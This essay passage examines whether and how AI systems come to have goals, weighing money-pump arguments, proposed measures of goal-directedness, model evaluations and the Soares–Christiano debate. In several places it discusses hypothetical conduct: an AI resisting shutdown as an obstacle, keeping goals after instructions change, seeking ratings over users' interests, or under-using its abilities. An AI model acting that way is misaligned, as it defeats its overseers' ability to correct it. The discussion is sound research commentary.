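The test can rule systems out only because it restricts which goals count. John Wentworth's rule about bacteria needed a similar restriction, that energy must be worth something to the cell. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall an even simpler way to make any system pass, which Stuart Russell described in 1998: if every outcome is worth zero, whatever a system does is optimal. They add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

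Barnett and Gillen are right that we can describe any system that succeeds at novel science as acting to achieve a goal, but this description is informative only because they also require success against new and varied obstacles. The catastrophic conclusion also requires that the goal concern the state of the world, and probably its state a long time from now. As AI Impacts points out, a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time acquiring resources.

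### Money pumps

A common argument for expecting the right kind of goal is that an AI without consistent preferences would lose out to one that had them. Suppose an AI has an apple. It prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay £1 for each swap it prefers. A trader can swap its apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for the original apple. The AI is then back where it started but £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the process. Philosophers call this a money pump. An AI that noticed the problem would have a reason to change its preferences.

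An AI that changes its preferences to fix an inconsistency might not improve them. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it treats oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, so its preferences still form a cycle. The money-pump argument identifies a pressure toward consistent preferences, but it doesn't show where a particular AI would end up.

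SJ Beard, who objects to treating agency as a category independent of human interests, makes the deeper criticism that the argument assumes an agent always either prefers one of two options or values them equally. In a counterexample Beard takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to being a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. This person doesn't value the two equally, because if they did, a small pay rise for either would decide the matter.

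Suppose this person can write for £50,000 a year, write for £49,000, or practise law. They prefer the better-paid writing job but have no preference between law and either writing job. A trader might get them to swap the £50,000 job for law, and then law for the £49,000 job, leaving them £1,000 a year worse off. Beard answers that they can refuse any swap that isn't a definite improvement. They would then turn down law and lose nothing.

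One might object that this rule is just a utility function under another name. Beard replies that the money-pump argument is supposed to establish something stronger, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. No such ranking explains the person's choices among the three jobs. All three would need the same score to explain why the person won't swap law for either writing job, or either writing job for law. But equal scores wouldn't explain why they always accept the extra £1,000.

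Beard's rule has a drawback: it keeps people in whichever career they started in. But it shows that an agent can avoid being exploited without ranking all its options. An AI without a complete ranking might have no preference between finishing a task and letting someone switch it off first. If so, it would have no reason to give anything up to prevent the interruption.

One commenter on Beard's post objected that the focus on utility was misplaced, because researchers have many other accounts of agency, and that by a looser standard agency is as natural a category as many others in biology. Beard conceded that talking about natural categories may not have been the best way to make the point, which was modeled on Parfit's view of personal identity. On that view, "the same person" is a useful summary of other facts that can break down in unusual cases. Another commenter argued that companies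 will pay for AIs that can run a business or trade shares, whatever philosophers conclude about ideal agents. This objection is more serious. It doesn't repair the money-pump argument, but it gives people another reason to expect goal-directed AI, and they can check it by watching what companies build.

### Measuring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to put a number on goal-directedness. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. It can tell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and each is equally likely. The method works like this:

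1. Choose a goal to test, such as getting the cheese.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of success, from pure guessing to never missing, while assuming as little else about it as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the real mouse does.
4. Calculate how much better this prediction is than tossing a coin.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability p, the score in bits is

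1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead. A longer series of choices allows a higher score, and a mouse that makes ten perfect choices of this kind scores 10 bits.

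A mouse that wanders at random scores zero, so not everything counts as goal-directed under this measure. The measure also gives sensible results in a simulated world of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. As the researchers made a program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best program's score fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the program's moves. The program always went to the nearest part of the target, so the best-fitting goal was to reach only those squares, rather than any of the four as the researchers had set.

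A system's score depends heavily on which outcomes we record. If we count its own actions as outcomes, any completely predictable system gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that an AI can seem to want to swap its fruit twice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goals about the text it writes. If we don't record what a system actually pursues, its score may be much too low.

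Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples support this conclusion less than they seem to. In one, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse moving at random behaves just like one that wants the black hole. But then the goal doesn't help predict which way the mouse will turn, so it correctly scores zero.

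Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. In a corridor that contains only cheese, all three goals predict the same behavior and get the same score. We could separate them by putting bread at the other end, but then we would have to ask whether the mouse wants bread or anything starchy. An experimenter can settle any one of these questions, but not all of them in advance. For an AI, the remaining questions may be the important ones, since a model that wants to please its users and one that wants high ratings might behave alike until they could get high ratings without pleasing users.

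Abel and colleagues argue more generally that agency exists only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices about how to judge a system. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, we have to choose where its boundary lies, what counts as causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Agency could still be measurable, since speed is also relative to a frame and physicists can measure it. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically, so two people who choose different boundaries for the same AI can't convert one result into the other.

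### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that most measures confuse wanting something with being able to get it. They define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

This formula can rank systems differently from the maximum-entropy measure of MacDermott and colleagues. Two mice illustrate the difference. A mouse with a cold can smell which side the cheese is on only 80 per cent of the time, but it always follows its nose. A distracted mouse always knows where the cheese is but goes the wrong way 10 per cent of the time.

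| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | Maximum-entropy score | Share of ability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cold | 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.0 |
| Distracted | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.8 |

The distracted mouse is more goal-directed by the maximum-entropy measure and less so by the other. The disagreement disappears if we can record what each mouse smells. The mouse with a cold then becomes completely predictable, and its maximum-entropy score rises to 1 bit. It is much harder to find out what an AI knows and can do.

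Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities by testing the models on each part of a task separately. They asked models to build towers from simulated blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings typically varied by about 10 per cent. A model could measure a block any number of times and average the results. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

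The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This agreement, which is the kind that thermometer makers looked for, is some evidence that the measure tracks a real property of the models. The evidence is limited because all the tasks involved blocks and the models date from early 2025 or before. The tests also cover only goals that the researchers gave the models. A model that worked half-heartedly on a tower would get the same score whether it was pursuing something else or nothing at all.

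In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigating a grid chose the best moves less often when it was further from its destination. It also behaved more erratically on grids that were larger or had more obstacles. We can't tell from these results whether the model was less able to plan a long route or made less effort to do so, which is the distinction Everitt and colleagues wanted to draw.

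### Consistent and erratic mistakes

If an AI has a goal that its developers didn't intend, we might expect its mistakes to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A steady model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, and so does an erratic model that answers 3 and −3 equally often. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the steady model, whose error is all bias, and 1 for the erratic one, whose error is all variance.

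The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but no more consistent, and sometimes less so, on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

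Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a model's squared error consists of 9 units of bias and 1 of variance, and a better model has 1 unit of each. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although the better model is no more erratic. A high score can mean that the model has stopped making most of its consistent mistakes.

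A model can also make consistent mistakes without having the wrong goals. One that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has probably misunderstood the physics. The tests mostly had clear right answers, so the developers had little chance to train the models towards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers do train on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improved and their other errors shrank. The models they tested are also well behind today's. Still, the results count against assuming that an AI that fails at a long task must have been pursuing something else.

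### Knowing how to get something and wanting it

In 2023 Nate Soares argued that the ability to carry out long, difficult tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same. He meant wanting in the behavioural sense that he and Yudkowsky later used in their book. We might say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, though we wouldn't normally say this of a blender. An AI that completes long projects has to be good at dealing with surprises, because such projects are full of them. Soares wrote that an AI like that treats a person trying to shut it down as just another obstacle.

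The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. A system may be very good at working out what would achieve X without wanting X. Such a system adapts to obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants X, but it will work on Y instead if we ask it what would achieve Y. Arguments for catastrophe depend on wants that people can't change in this way and can't discover by testing. Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AIs wouldn't be able to do before they had wants of the dangerous kind.

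One reply is to consider the whole system that contains the model. Suppose a simple program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards X and carries out the answer. Together they will pursue X past all sorts of obstacles, even if the model alone has no goals. But X is still a line of text that someone can edit. The combined system is dangerous in Soares's sense only if it would act to prevent that edit, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

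Soares also argued that nobody could get a complete plan from an AI in advance, because a plan that covered every possible surprise would be far too long, so the AI would have to keep thinking as events unfolded. But people could keep asking it for the next step. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates the AI's actions every hour by how promising they look. This training might produce an AI that wants good ratings for the next hour and doesn't care how the project turns out. The training might also be less effective than training on final results, though nobody in the discussion knew how large the difference would be.

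One commenter in the discussion did make an advance prediction, giving a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random one from an American bookshop. He was also fairly confident that such an AI could still be a mere tool. Another commenter pointed out that people disagreed about the second claim, and that nobody had said how to tell a tool from an agent. Judges could test the first claim without any theory, but the second depended on the word "tool", which was as undefined as "want".

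The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to close the gap with examples of thermostats, wasps and beavers. If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 67 °F, it keeps heating the house indefinitely. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that left a cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it checked inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. This happened forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A beaver, with its much larger brain, can probably notice that rotten twigs break and look for different ones.

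Yudkowsky and Soares argue that animals kept moving in this direction because general strategies work against more obstacles. For example, a driver who has learned a map can plan new routes, unlike one who has memorized a list of turns. This explains well why planning evolved gradually. However, they admit that nobody can tell from the outside whether the more adaptable wasp learned from experience or just had slightly better reflexes. The series also stops well short of an animal that protects its goals from change. A beaver's repairs to its dam don't show whether it would resist losing the urge to make them.

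AI Impacts describes a similar series that starts with a thermostat and ends with a system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 °F. Many useful machines could lie between the two. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". This would work in most circumstances, but the robot would not tend to look for new methods or make itself more consistent. Whether developers would stop at such a machine depends on how much more useful they find one that plans.

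### Why should the pattern continue?

Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting what something will do from its beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) contrasts it with two other ways of making predictions. Physics works best for a rock sliding down a hill. We usually predict a computer's behavior by assuming it will do what its designers intended, and a person's by asking what they want and what they think will get it for them. In Dennett's view, there is no further fact about whether something is really an agent. Martians who could predict our every movement from physics might have no use for the idea that we want things.

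The AI researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed with this account of agency, but thought that it left the argument for catastrophe without support. Its conclusion is that an AI will do something it has never done before, and the usual explanation is that the AI has a goal. But if "it has a goal" only means that goals have predicted its behaviour well so far, we can ask why they should keep doing so in a situation unlike any we have seen. No one has observed an AI in a situation that involved human extinction. Wedgwood was in a similar position when he used clay to measure heat far beyond the range in which he had compared the clay with silver.

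jbkjr replied that we could require our account of an AI's goals to predict its behaviour in new situations as well, but granted that building such an account would take further assumptions about how the AI works inside. Shah agreed. He thought the argument for catastrophe needed something like details of the AI's mechanism, trends from earlier systems, or knowledge of what training tends to produce. This seems right, and it limits what any behavioural measure can contribute. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about theirs, which covers only the situations that a system actually meets. They suggest that researchers might distinguish real goals from accidental ones by changing those situations and seeing which goals still predict what the system does.

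Soares later gave an example of a pattern that broke in new conditions. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that people wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible. The invention of birth control showed that people had wanted things like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which had happened to spread their genes in earlier conditions. One commenter doubted that careful observers would have made this mistake, since people have probably tried to avoid pregnancy for as long as they have known what causes it.

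Soares used the example to argue that an AI may pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. But it also supports Shah's point, because the aliens' account could have fitted everything they had seen and still failed later. Someone who watches an AI and concludes that it has a dangerous goal, or a harmless one, could be wrong in the same way. If the commenter is right, the aliens could have avoided the mistake by looking for cases where what people enjoyed differed from what spread their genes.

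### Will "goal" split?

Leonard Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency has five dimensions, and that a system can score high on one and low on another.

| Dimension | What it involves | Something that has it, at least minimally |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states despite disturbances | A chess program |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning from experience | A program that learns to play games |
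| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | A robot that pursues goals |
| Planning | Acting now for the sake of something later | A scrub jay |
| Intentionality | Having reasons and being able to reflect on them | A human being |

Dung thinks the other four require at least a little goal-directedness, but that otherwise any combination is conceivable. A person who is paralysed except for their eyes may score high on everything but efficacy. A language model that only answers questions has no efficacy or initiative, although developers can give it much of both by connecting it to tools and letting it run.

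Even the first dimension covers two kinds of control. In goal-directed control, an animal represents the outcome of an action and how much it values that outcome. In habitual control, it has only learned which action to take. The two can look the same until the value of the outcome changes. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, taught them to associate the pellets with sickness. Back at the lever, the rats pressed it less, although pressing it had never made them ill. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing as before.

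Researchers could adapt this experiment to an AI agent. They would teach it that the result of a familiar task had become worthless, without training it further on the task itself, and see whether it stopped. Stopping would be evidence that it was choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, at least in that task. A high score on the maximum-entropy measure would not be evidence of this, because a rat with a strong habit is also very predictable.

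"Goal" will therefore probably split, as "gene" did. For the argument about catastrophe, the most important division may be between a goal that lasts only as long as an instruction and one that an AI keeps when the instruction changes, a distinction that cuts across Dung's dimensions. Companies have obvious reasons to build AIs that plan further ahead, act without prompting and use more tools, but much less reason to want an AI that keeps pursuing old instructions after they change. If AIs acquire lasting goals anyway, they will do so because of how training works, and measuring how well they pursue the goals in their prompts won't reveal the lasting ones.
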